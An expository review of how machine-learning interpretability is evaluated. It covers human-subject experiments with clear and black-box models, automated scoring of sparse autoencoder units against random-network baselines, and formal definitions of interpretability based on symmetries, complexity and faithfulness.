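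Lay participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The simplest version of the model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000. Another used six more inputs, such as distance to the subway. In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to see the version with two inputs or the one with eight, and to see either its weights (a "clear" model) or only its predictions (a "black box"). A fifth group had no model. On the ten ordinary apartments in the test, both versions made the same predictions after rounding, so only the presentation differed. For each apartment, participants guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

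The average results for the ordinary apartments were:

| Model shown | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance between own estimate and the model's | Error in own estimate of the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, two inputs | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Clear, eight inputs | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Black box, two inputs | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Black box, eight inputs | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
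| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

People were best at simulating the clear model with two inputs, as the researchers had predicted. But showing the weights helped only when the model had two inputs. With eight, people who saw the weights did slightly worse than people who saw a black box.

The researchers had also predicted that people would follow the clear two-input model more closely than the eight-input black box, but they found no significant difference. Following the model more closely would have helped people, because its estimates were better than theirs on average. Across both model sizes, people if anything followed clear models a little less closely than black boxes, though the researchers had not registered this comparison.

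The researchers used two unusual apartments to test whether people could catch the model's mistakes. One was a real one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms, which had sold for $649,000. The two-input version of the model predicted $1.19 million because it gave bathrooms so much weight. The other was an invented one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet, which both versions priced at about $1.5 million. The researchers had guessed that people who saw the weights would be better at correcting such prices. Instead, on the three-bathroom apartment, these people stayed closer to the inflated price than people with a black box did. The published test statistics imply a modest difference, about a fifth of a standard deviation (the typical spread of people's answers). A second experiment with 750 people and lower prices gave the same result, with a difference of about a third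 of a standard deviation. On the two-bathroom apartment, both groups stayed about equally close to the model's price, although people who saw the weights made larger errors about the actual price.

In the third experiment, people estimated every price themselves before they saw a model. This let the researchers measure the "weight of advice", or how far people move towards the model's estimate. If someone first says $800,000, the model predicts $1 million and she settles on $900,000, the weight is 0.5. This weight did not differ significantly between the clear two-input model and the eight-input black box. This time, people who saw the model's weights corrected its mistakes about as well as the others. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people in the earlier experiments, and that people who first looked at an apartment on their own were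 more likely to notice its odd layout.

They tested this in a fourth experiment, in which half the participants saw a message pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the weights were again worse at correcting the model than people who didn't, but with the message there was no significant difference between the two groups. This fits the idea that the weights distracted people, though none of the three registered tests directly checks whether the message changed the effect of seeing the weights.

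Users of the clear two-input model were worse at catching model errors than users of a black box. A researcher who had measured only how well people could simulate the models would have called the clear one the most interpretable, and might have recommended it to people whose job is to catch errors. Forward simulation is a more useful measure when the goal is to predict the model, for example when field workers have to apply a rule from memory.

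The experiments used one kind of model in one domain, and doctors or data scientists may behave differently from lay people. The researchers, for example, designed the unusual apartments by reading the model's weights and noticing that it overvalued bathrooms. The weights helped them find a mistake, but they were experts who were looking for one and had plenty of time.

### Longer rules and new concepts

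If an explanation is too complicated, its designer has to decide what to simplify. A group that included Doshi-Velez and Kim studied this problem in some of the field's early experiments. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) gave people a single task. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) extended the experiments to three tasks in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*.

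The explanations were decision sets, lists of rules that each link a condition to an outcome. For example, one rule might be that if it is raining and the weekend, an alien wants vegetables or spices. The researchers wrote the rules by hand, and made them about aliens' meals and medicines so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. In Lage and colleagues' version, participants had to recommend something that fitted the rules (simulation), check a recommendation (verification), or say whether a change in the situation would make a good recommendation bad or a bad one good (counterfactual). The researchers recruited 900 people online but kept only the 367 who did well enough on practice questions, so the results come from people who could already do the tasks.

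The experiments varied the length of the explanation, how often conditions were repeated, and the number of cognitive chunks. Doshi-Velez and Kim's original notion of a chunk is too vague for chunks to be counted, so the experiments defined a chunk as a combination of conditions, joined by "and" and "or", that could recur in the rules. Some explanations named each chunk and defined it on its own line, for example using "windy" to mean that the alien is checking the news or coughing. Others spelled out "checking the news or coughing" each time.

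Lage and colleagues estimated how much each change added to the time people needed for a correct answer. The ranges cover the meal and medicine versions:

| Change to the explanation | Added time |
|---|---|
| One more rule | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds |
| One more term in each rule's outcome | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds |
| One more cognitive chunk | about 6 seconds |
| Naming the chunks instead of spelling them out | 8 to 13 seconds |
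| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9 to 1.9 seconds (not significant) |

The effects of chunks and of naming them were significant in both versions, and those of extra rules and terms in only one.

Psychologists have found that people remember more when they can group items into meaningful units. For example, "CIAFBINSA" is much easier to remember as "CIA", "FBI", "NSA". Narayanan and colleagues therefore expected that adding chunks would slow people down, but that naming them would save time compared with long rules. Instead, people were faster with fewer, longer lines than with named chunks. Lage and colleagues suggest that the definitions may have made the explanation harder to scan, and that highlighting the relevant terms might help.

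This result probably shouldn't discourage designers from using concepts that their users already know. Every question was about a new alien, so participants had to look up each name and had little chance to learn it, whereas a doctor doesn't need to look up "neurological disorder". Lage and colleagues also cite a 2016 study by Schmid and colleagues, in which intermediate concepts that people recognised sometimes made simulation faster. So although the chunks in an explanation are easy to count, the effort each one takes may depend on the reader.

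None of the changes to the explanations significantly affected accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, and they think this led people to spend longer on hard explanations instead of making more mistakes. Under a strict time limit, like the emergency doctor's two minutes, hard explanations might cause more errors. Accuracy was, however, lower on counterfactual questions than on the simulation task.

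Participants also rated how hard each explanation was to use, from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard). These ratings mostly followed response time, with each extra chunk adding about 0.2 points and each extra rule only 0.05. But participants earned a fixed amount per task, so anything that slowed them down also cut their hourly pay, and they may have disliked slower explanations for that reason. The agreement between ratings and response time, which contrasts with Hase and Bansal's finding about ratings and simulation, therefore may not mean that ratings can replace timing.

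### Explanations written by language models

A language model can explain its answers in words, although the explanation may not describe how it reached them. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether such explanations still help people predict the model's answers. Participants saw a yes-or-no question and the answer of a "robot", which was GPT-4. They then predicted its answer to a changed question, such as "Do some birds fly?" after "Do all birds fly?". The study used 50 original questions with seven changed versions of each. Participants predicted without the model's explanation in the first phase and with it in the second.

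The explanations made people's predictions more accurate, though some of the gain might come from seeing the questions a second time. Still, this kind of comparison is essential, because correcting for the base rate isn't enough here. Another of the questions was "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", and anyone who knows the right answer can predict what a usually correct model will say without learning anything about the model.

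How much an explanation helps also depends on who is predicting. Hong and Roth repeated the test with two language models instead of people. The explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 0.31 and the stronger one's by about 0.15, mainly because the stronger model could already predict more without them. If people are similar, an explanation will look more useful in a test with novices than in one with experts. The type of task also matters. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026), researchers who extended counterfactual simulation to longer generated texts in 2025 found that explanations helped more with tasks that depend on skill than with those that depend on knowledge.

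Hong and Roth's result is more encouraging than that of Hase and Bansal, who found no method that definitely improved both forward and counterfactual simulation on text. The two studies tested different kinds of explanation, so they don't contradict each other. Like the apartment experiments, Hong and Roth's study found that the right information can make a model easier to predict. But its participants only predicted the robot's answers and never had to decide whether to believe them, which the clear model didn't help people do in the apartment experiments.

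## Scoring interpretability without human subjects

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, and some interpretability methods produce far too many items for people to score. The sparse autoencoder that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million units, and a person who spent one minute on each would need about 65 years without a break. Researchers who develop sparse autoencoders also want to compare many versions quickly. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) required every evaluation in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, to finish within one to two hours.

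A computed score can replace human subjects only if researchers have already shown that it rises and falls with people's performance on the task, for similar models and users. To also serve as evidence of what a network has learned, the score must be low for a network that has learned nothing.

### Counting inputs, rules and active units

The simplest proxies measure a model's size, such as the number of inputs in a linear model, the number of rules in a list, or the depth of a tree. They take almost no computation, but the experiments with people support them only for some tasks. In the apartment experiments, seeing the weights of a two-input model made the model easier to predict but didn't help people catch its mistakes. In the alien experiments, more complex rules slowed people down without making them significantly less accurate.

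Comparing sizes across types of model is even harder. Suppose a bank has three equally accurate loan models: a linear model with six inputs, a list of six rules, and a model that compares each applicant with six past customers. Counting inputs, rules and customers gives each model a size of six. But if each rule has three conditions and each past customer has twenty recorded facts, the bank could just as well count those and get sizes of 6, 18 and 120. That ranking isn't obviously right either, since a loan officer may understand a familiar kind of customer at a glance.

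To compare these units, the bank has to know how much effort each one requires from a reader, and it can only learn that from people. In the alien experiments, one extra cognitive chunk added as much response time as five or six extra rules. The ratio would probably be different for concepts that readers already know. Some researchers look for a common unit in mathematics instead, such as the length of a model's shortest description, but they would still have to show that people find shorter descriptions easier.

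Sparse autoencoders have a size measure of their own. An autoencoder approximates a network's internal state $x$ as

$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j$$

where $d_j$ is a direction (a fixed list of numbers) that belongs to unit $j$, and $z_j$ is how active the unit is. Training adjusts the directions so that the sum comes close to $x$ while most of the $z_j$ are zero. The number of units that are active at once, called $L_0$, is the usual measure of sparsity. Researchers hope that if few units are active, each will stand for one thing that a person can recognise.

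Karvonen and colleagues found that a low $L_0$ often helps human interpretability, but they point out how the proxy can fail. An autoencoder with unlimited units could give every possible state its own unit. It would have an $L_0$ of 1 and reproduce every state perfectly, but nobody would learn anything about the network from it. Ordinary autoencoders have a milder version of the problem. A unit that seems to mark words starting with "S" may be inactive on 5 per cent of them because more specific units activate on those words instead. This lowers $L_0$ but makes the unit's meaning less clear.

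In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial states from 3,200 known directions and tested whether sparse autoencoders could recover those directions. In the more realistic version of the test, four kinds of autoencoder each accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the states. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. An autoencoder can therefore be sparse and fairly accurate without finding most of the directions.

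### Describing a unit and testing the description

A more direct way to score a unit is to have a language model describe it and then test the description. Korznikov and colleagues followed a typical procedure:

1. They ran the network on a large collection of text and gathered up to 15 of the passages on which the unit was most active.
2. They gave these passages to a language model, GPT-4o-mini, and asked for a short description of what they had in common, such as "math expressions".
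3. They gave the description to a separate copy of GPT-4o-mini, together with 100 new passages. The unit was active on 50 of these and inactive on the other 50, which they had picked at random. The copy had to predict which were which.
4. They took the share of correct predictions as the unit's score, and averaged the scores of 200 units.

This resembles a forward simulation with a language model as the participant, but the participant predicts one unit's activity instead of the network's output. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* points out that the description depends only on when the unit is active. A high score therefore gives no information about whether the unit affects what the network does.

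The procedure above, in which the scorer judges whole passages, is called detection. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues compare it with several alternatives in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026). In fuzzing, the scorer judges whether marked tokens (words or pieces of words) in each passage fit the description. In simulation, which Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2023, the scorer predicts how active the unit is at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

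For yes-or-no predictions, a common score is balanced accuracy, the average of two shares:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of active cases caught} + \text{share of inactive cases rejected})$$

Suppose a unit is active on passages about mortgages, and a language model describes it as "text about borrowing money". Using this description, the scorer correctly identifies 90 per cent of the active passages and rejects 80 per cent of the inactive ones, so the balanced accuracy is (0.90 + 0.80)/2 = 0.85. But the inactive passages were random, and few were about money. If the researcher replaces them with inactive passages about credit cards and student loans, the scorer might reject only 40 per cent. The balanced accuracy would then fall to (0.90 + 0.40)/2 = 0.65, although neither the unit nor its description has changed. A score of 0.85 therefore means little unless the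 researcher also reports where the inactive passages came from.

If the scorer gives a confidence level instead of a yes or no, researchers often report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen active example gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen inactive one. As with balanced accuracy, guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect scorer gets 1.

*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) adapted the intruder test from topic models to the units of sparse autoencoders, and gave it to both people and language models. Their scores had a correlation of 0.84, so a language model can probably stand in for people on this test. But detection scores had a correlation of only 0.50 with people's intruder scores, and so account for about a quarter of the variation in them. A detection score is therefore a rough guide to whether people can see what a unit's examples have in common.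 Neither test measures whether the unit's description would help anyone use or correct the model.

### Trained and random transformers

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether description scores are low for a network that has learned nothing. The researchers used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Like most language models, these are transformers, neural networks that first look up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token and then process these lists in a series of layers.

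The researchers compared each trained model with three randomised versions. In the first, they replaced all the weights, including the embeddings, with random numbers with the same mean and variance as the trained weights. In the second, they kept the trained embeddings and randomised the rest. The third was the model before its first training step. As a control, they also ran the trained model on noise, drawing new random numbers for a token each time it occurred.

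For each version, they trained sparse autoencoders on the states after various layers, using 100 million tokens of text. They then sampled 100 units from each autoencoder and had the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 write descriptions and make the predictions. They mainly used fuzzing and repeated the comparison with detection.

The results for the largest model and the variety of tokens on which units were active were:

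| Version | Fuzzing scores, largest model | Variety of tokens per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Well above chance | Increases in later layers |
| Randomised (all three) | Overlap with those of the trained model | Mostly low, with no such increase |
| Control | Near chance | High in all layers |

The detection scores were also similar for trained and randomised models, and so were several measures of how well the autoencoders reproduced the internal states. The similarity persisted when the researchers used ten times as much text on two of the models and when they changed the size and sparsity of the autoencoders on another. They also deliberately trained a very small autoencoder, which reproduced the states clearly worse but had about the same description scores.

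The overlap was weaker for the smallest model, whose randomised versions had relatively low scores, and the gap narrowed in larger models. This fits an earlier result from Anthropic, cited by Heap and colleagues, in which description scores separated trained from random single-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues tested only one family of models on one collection of text, and used only one language model to write the descriptions.

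The trained and randomised models did differ in what their units responded to. To measure this, the researchers took the passages on which a unit was most active and calculated the share $p_i$ of its total activity that fell on each distinct token $i$. They then computed the entropy of these shares:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

A unit that is active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0 bits, and a unit whose activity is spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the randomised models, most units were active on one token or a few. For example, one unit in the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model was active on "papers" and another on "trainers". In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties.

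Entropy alone isn't a good measure of abstraction, because the control also had high entropy even though its units had no recognisable meaning. Entropy has to be read together with the description scores. In the randomised models, units that responded to more tokens tended to have descriptions that scored worse. Only the trained models had units that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions.

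The scores are probably high because a random network preserves the identity of its input. The same token always enters with the same numbers, so an autoencoder can find a unit for it even after several random layers. In the control, the numbers changed at every occurrence, which made this impossible. Heap and colleagues also generalize the argument. If a state is a sum of a few directions, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by any weight matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which is a sum of equally few directions. Transformers also contain nonlinear steps, but in small experiments random networks with these steps seemed to preserve sparse structure or even increase it. Heap and colleagues leave open which of these effects explains their main result.

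The high scores for random networks are reasonable in one sense. If a unit is active on the word "papers", then "the word 'papers'" is a good description of it, and people would find it easy to understand. But the score doesn't show that training taught the network anything about papers. Heap and colleagues therefore call the common measures "useful but insufficient proxies". They recommend that researchers routinely report the same scores for randomised networks and develop measures of how abstract a unit's meaning is. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

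### Better baselines and harder tests

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the network, which was trained. In one version, they kept each unit's direction close to its random starting point throughout training. The average description score was about 0.88, slightly below the 0.90 for a normal autoencoder. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, scored one autoencoder five times with different random seeds and found that two single runs must differ by about 0.016 for the difference to be reliable.

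This baseline was less random than it sounds, though, because its directions could move during training until their cosine similarity with the starting point fell to 0.8, where 1 means no change. A direction at that limit can still have a similarity of 0.6 with a learned direction at right angles to the starting point. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions usually have a similarity close to 0, so the baseline could still learn a lot. A stricter version fixed at random which patterns activated each unit, and only about 30 per cent of its units scored above 0.7. Description scores evidently differed between that autoencoder and a normal one, but the experiment can't show whether they differ between trained and random networks.

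Van der Ben and colleagues examined the scoring procedure by varying the text collection, the sample of passages, the model that wrote the descriptions and the wording of the descriptions. Together these choices affected the scores more than the type of autoencoder did. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between units, and regarded anything below 0.5 as poor. When they only reworded the descriptions, detection had a reliability of 0.82 on one model and 0.93 on the other, but fuzzing had only 0.24 and 0.27. When they drew a new sample of passages, every kind of score had a reliability below 0.5.

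Noise in fuzzing, Heap and colleagues' main score, probably didn't hide a real difference between trained and random networks. Van der Ben and colleagues found that average scores stayed fairly stable even when the scores of individual units didn't, and Heap and colleagues compared groups of 100 units. The noise matters more for picking out the ten most interpretable units, because a new sample of passages may well produce a different ten.

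A high score may not depend on the description. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined fuzzing tests stored on the website Neuronpedia for 500 units of the language model GPT-2 small. Neuronpedia had usually cut the active passages so that the unit's strongest response fell on the middle token. A rule that ignored the description and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that took the tests. Neuronpedia hadn't stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from its code. If the marks in the inactive passages were placed at random instead, the rule's accuracy would be 0.880. A second rule, which used only the number of marks and not their positions, reached 0.969.

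The language models don't seem to have exploited the shortcut, since they rarely followed the position of the mark in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer. Chen's remedy is to report each score beside that of the best rule that ignores the description, and to repeat the test with the descriptions shuffled among the units. On new passages without the position cue, one commercial model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the actual activity, which fell to 0.013 after shuffling. This is good evidence that the descriptions contained information about the units, but a description such as "the word 'papers'" would pass the same test in a random network.

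Harder inactive examples may have the same limitation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds passages that activate a unit with a similar direction but not the unit being described. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) proposes a related score, which tests whether a description fits passages that activate its own unit better than passages that activate specific similar units. That score would expose vague descriptions such as "plural nouns", which 101 units share in one set of annotations, and would also help with the mortgage unit. But units that respond to a single token are easy to describe precisely, so a random network might do as well as a trained one on these tests, or better, and only a comparison with random weights could settle whether it does.

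Measures that don't rely on descriptions may do better. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study of chess games, in which autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. They caution that chess is very different from language. Concepts in language are usually rare, which suits a sparse method, but a useful chess concept such as a knight fork needn't be. For language, one alternative is sparse probing, which Karvonen and colleagues include in SAEBench. It measures how well one or a few units identify a concept such as a person's profession, so it only covers concepts for which researchers already have labelled examples. It also hardly distinguished the partly random autoencoders of Korznikov and colleagues, which scored 0.69, from normal ones, which scored 0.72.

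Some researchers still use the description score as their main measure of interpretability. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a score of 0.866 for the neurons of a network designed to keep most of them inactive. An ordinary network that predicted text equally well scored 0.605, and guessing would give 0.5. The difference suggests that the sparse network's neurons are easier to describe. However, rarely active neurons may be easy to describe even before training, so one would have to score the same design with random weights to find out how much of the 0.866 is due to training.

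## Mathematical definitions of interpretability

Model size and description scores are proxies, so researchers have to show separately that each one tracks what people understand. Some researchers try to avoid this by writing an equation that defines what it means for someone to understand a model, then deriving their tests from it. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) propose a particularly direct version in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*. They argue that no earlier definition helps anyone design an interpretable model.

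### A model, a user and a translation

The definition has three parts. The model is a function $m$ that turns an input $x$ into an output. The user is also a function, $h$, which stands for how she reasons from a description of a case to a conclusion. The translation $\tau$ puts the model's inputs and outputs into her terms. The model is interpretable to this user if

$$\tau(m(x)) = h(\tau(x)) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

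Barbiero and colleagues define inference equivariance as an equality between two results. The first comes from running the model and translating its output, and the second comes from translating the input and having the user work out the answer herself. This resembles a perfect score on a forward simulation, except that the equality must hold for every possible input and the definition makes the translation explicit.

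Suppose a bank's model sends a loan application to a human reviewer if the customer is new or the loan is large, but not both. This rule is an "exclusive or". If both are true, the bank rejects the application without a review. An employee believes the model sends an application to a reviewer whenever at least one of the two is true, which is an ordinary "or".

| New customer | Large loan | Model: review? | Employee's prediction | Agreement |
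|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |

The equation fails on one input, so the model isn't fully interpretable to her. But Barbiero and colleagues treat interpretability as a spectrum and call a model partially interpretable if the equation holds for some of the inputs. They don't say how to calculate the degree. An obvious choice is the share of cases in which the two sides agree:

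$$\text{degree} = \sum_x p(x)\,\big[\tau(m(x)) = h(\tau(x))\big]$$

Here $p(x)$ is the share of cases with input $x$, and the bracket is 1 if the two sides are equal and 0 otherwise. If all four inputs are equally common, the degree is 0.75. If new customers with large loans make up 40 per cent of cases and the other three inputs 20 per cent each, the degree drops to 0.60, although neither the model nor the employee's belief has changed. Always answering "no review" would do just as well. If new customers never ask for large loans, the degree is 1 even though the employee's rule is wrong. A degree of interpretability therefore means little unless the mix of cases is also known.

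The translation can also hide a disagreement between the employee and the model. Suppose a fault in the employee's form leaves both boxes empty when both should be ticked. She then predicts "no review" for new customers with large loans, as the model does, and the equation holds for all four inputs. To exclude such cases, Barbiero and colleagues require a sound translation, in which a term applies to the same objects before and after translation, as "red" and the Latin "rubrum" do. The faulty form isn't sound because it describes new customers as existing ones.

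Some bad translations still lead to correct predictions. If the employee learns the right rule but the form reverses both boxes, new customers appear as old and large loans as small. She will still predict every decision correctly, because flipping both inputs doesn't change whether exactly one of them is true. Barbiero and colleagues call a similar case a "reasoning shortcut". Someone therefore has to check separately what the terms refer to.

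### Why nobody can check every input

A table for $D$ yes-or-no inputs has $2^D$ rows. For a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels, that is $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$. A computer that checked a billion rows per second would need about 40 trillion years to check them all. Barbiero and colleagues incorrectly write that $2^{100}$ is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is usually estimated at around $10^{80}$.

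Sampling takes much less work. If a user correctly predicts the model's output in 1,000 randomly chosen cases, a researcher can be about 95 per cent confident that the user would be wrong in fewer than 0.3 per cent of similar cases. This is enough for many purposes, but it is weak evidence about rare inputs, such as the apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom, or about cases that differ from those in the sample.

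Barbiero and colleagues replace the raw input with a few concepts to get a guarantee. If five yes-or-no concepts contain everything in an image that matters for the output, a table with 32 rows covers every image. The formal condition is $I(Y; X \mid C) = 0$, which means that the image $X$ gives no further information about the output $Y$ once the concepts $C$ are known. They prove that a check can take fewer steps than the full table exactly when such a smaller set of concepts exists and the translation is sound.

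The reduction applies only to the step from concepts to output. Checking whether the model assigns "round" to the right images would still require considering every possible image, so the theorem assumes that the translation is sound.

### Four symmetries

In the January 2026 position paper *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero and co-authors hypothesise that four symmetries are enough to define interpretability, and they count a model as interpretable only if it satisfies all four. A symmetry is a transformation that leaves some property unchanged, as rotating a circle leaves its shape unchanged.

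| Symmetry | What it requires | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Inference equivariance | The user can hold a mental model whose predictions match the translated outputs | Models whose outputs the user can't predict |
| Information invariance | A much smaller set of variables keeps everything in the input that matters for the output | Standard methods that give each raw input an importance score, since they don't guarantee that such a set exists |
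| Concept-closure invariance | The model's terms apply to the same objects as the user's | Decision trees and additive models that work on raw pixels |
| Structural invariance | The model belongs to a class that the user can reason about, such as linear models | Sparse autoencoders, and models that compute their output from concepts with an unrestricted neural network |

The 2025 definition consists only of the first symmetry, being able to predict a model's outputs. In the position paper, this is necessary but not enough, because a user may predict a model correctly without understanding how it works inside. This fits the apartment experiments, in which people were not best at catching the mistakes of the model they predicted best.

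Some of the exclusions depend on the input more than on the type of model. A small decision tree that splits on age and blood pressure can pass the third test, while an equally small tree that splits on the brightness of pixel 40 fails, because one pixel's brightness doesn't correspond to any concept people use. The fourth test depends on the user. A student who can reason only about linear formulas can't interpret a quadratic one, but a researcher may be able to.

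### From symmetries to constraints

*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea into a procedure. A designer states what a particular user needs, expresses each need as a symmetry, and converts each symmetry into a number that is zero when the symmetry holds. The paper applies this procedure to a user who has a fixed vocabulary of concepts, a way to score how well each concept applies, and limited time and computing power. There are three symmetries for this user, and inference equivariance is no longer one of them. The paper treats a person's ability to simulate the model as part of what the third symmetry captures.

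Concept alignment requires the model's concept scores to move in the same direction as the user's. If $z$ is an input, $z'$ a changed version of it, $c^h$ the user's score for a concept and $c$ the model's, then

$$c^h(z') > c^h(z) \;\Rightarrow\; c(z') > c(z)$$

If the user thinks an enlarged apple is bigger, the model's score for "size" has to rise, but it doesn't matter by how much.

The output must also depend on nothing except the concepts. If a change to the input leaves every concept score the same, it has to leave the output $f$ the same:

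$$c(z') = c(z) \;\Rightarrow\; f(z') = f(z)$$

This rules out a model that recognises apples partly by the background of the photograph, unless the background is one of the concepts.

Finally, the output must depend on the concepts in a way the user can reason about. For a user who understands linear formulas, the test is whether the output at any point equals the average of the outputs at equal distances on either side:

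$$f(c) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f(c+\delta) + f(c-\delta)\big)$$

A straight line passes. For $f(c) = c^2$, the right-hand side comes to $c^2 + \delta^2$, so a quadratic rule fails.

The violation score for the second symmetry compares the directions in which the output changes with those in which the concepts change. For a model with one output and one concept, it is 1 minus the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions. Suppose a credit score equals 3 × income + 4 × postcode rating, and the user's only concept is income. The output changes in the direction (3, 4) and the concept in the direction (1, 0), so the violation is 1 − 9/25 = 0.64. If the bank records the postcode rating in units a tenth of the size, the formula becomes 3 × income + 0.4 × rating, and the violation falls to 1 − 9/9.16, or about 0.02, even though every applicant gets the same credit score as before. A violation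 of zero stays zero in any units, but other values can depend on how the inputs are scaled.

A designer can use the numbers as penalties during training, but then the symmetries hold only approximately, and mainly for inputs like the training data. A designer can instead build the symmetries into the network. If a network computes its output from the concept scores alone, using a linear formula, the second and third symmetries hold for every input, so they don't need to be tested. This is how the approach replaces the $10^{30}$-row table.

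Concept alignment is harder to build in, and none of the dozens of existing methods that Barbiero and colleagues compare builds it in. Their own construction guarantees the right order only for the pairs of examples used to build it. They also found that models can get the order wrong for simple concepts. They made copies of a digit image, each with more red than the last, and tested whether three vision-language models ranked the copies correctly. The models mostly disagreed with one another, and two sometimes gave different answers when the same two images appeared in the opposite order.

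### Whether accuracy and interpretability can coexist

The main claim in *The Standard Interpretable Model* is that a model can satisfy the symmetries and still be as accurate as an opaque one. To test this, the researchers trained small language models on simple stories, using 623 concepts. A model that predicted the next token from the concepts alone had a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) more than ten times that of an ordinary model. Adding a residual, a second component that can use information outside the concepts, closed most of the gap.

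However, when the residual is on, two texts with identical concept scores can lead to different predictions, which violates the second symmetry. Turning the residual off restores the symmetry but makes the perplexity about as bad as the concept-only model's. Barbiero and colleagues designed the residual so that it can't affect how the interpretable part learns, and changing a concept had about the same effect on the predictions with and without the residual. This is useful to someone who wants to steer the model. But the network needs the residual on to predict accurately and off to be fully interpretable, so the claim that there is no compromise on interpretability seems too strong.

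A related experiment used Steerling-8B, a language model with about 33,000 concepts that humans can label. Its predictions depended almost entirely on around 500 of them at a time, which Barbiero and colleagues accept is still too many for a person to inspect. When they kept only 16, the model's predictions got worse.

### How hard it is to answer questions about a model

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares classes of model by how hard it is for a computer to answer a given question about a model's decision. The class for which the question is easier to answer counts as more interpretable for that question. This definition does not depend on the user. The models studied have yes-or-no inputs and outputs.

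| Question | Decision tree | Linear model with a threshold | Network with several layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| How few inputs would have to change to reverse the decision? | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that settles the decision, whatever the others are? | Hard | Fast | Harder still |
| How many ways of filling in the missing inputs lead to approval? | Fast | Hard | Hard |

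A method is "fast" if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody knows a method that is always fast for the hard questions, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

In the bank example, the first question exposes the employee's mistake. For a new customer who wants a large loan, changing either fact alone would reverse the model's decision, but under the employee's rule both would have to change.

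These results support the common belief that trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks. Whether trees or linear models are more interpretable depends on the question asked about the model. But the results describe the worst case as models grow, so they don't rank two particular models. A tree with a thousand splits may be easy for a computer to analyze but impossible for an emergency doctor to follow in two minutes, while a network with three units may be easy for both. The results also measure only how quickly a computer can find an answer, which doesn't show whether a person will understand it.

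### Matching the steps inside the model

Under the definitions so far, a user could understand a model through a rule that gives the same outputs but computes them differently. That isn't enough for researchers who study how networks work internally. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. They call it explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate results match the model's activations at each layer, for inputs from a stated distribution.

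The bank's rule shows the difference. Suppose a network first computes "new or large, or both" and "both new and large", and triggers a review if the first is true and the second is false. An explanation instead computes "new but not large" and "large but not new", and triggers a review if either is true.

| New customer | Large loan | Network's two steps | Explanation's two steps | Output of both |
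|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The explanation always gives the right output, but its steps match the network's on only two of the four inputs. It could mislead someone who wanted to change the network by editing its second unit. A related approach, causal abstraction, tests such explanations by intervening on the steps.

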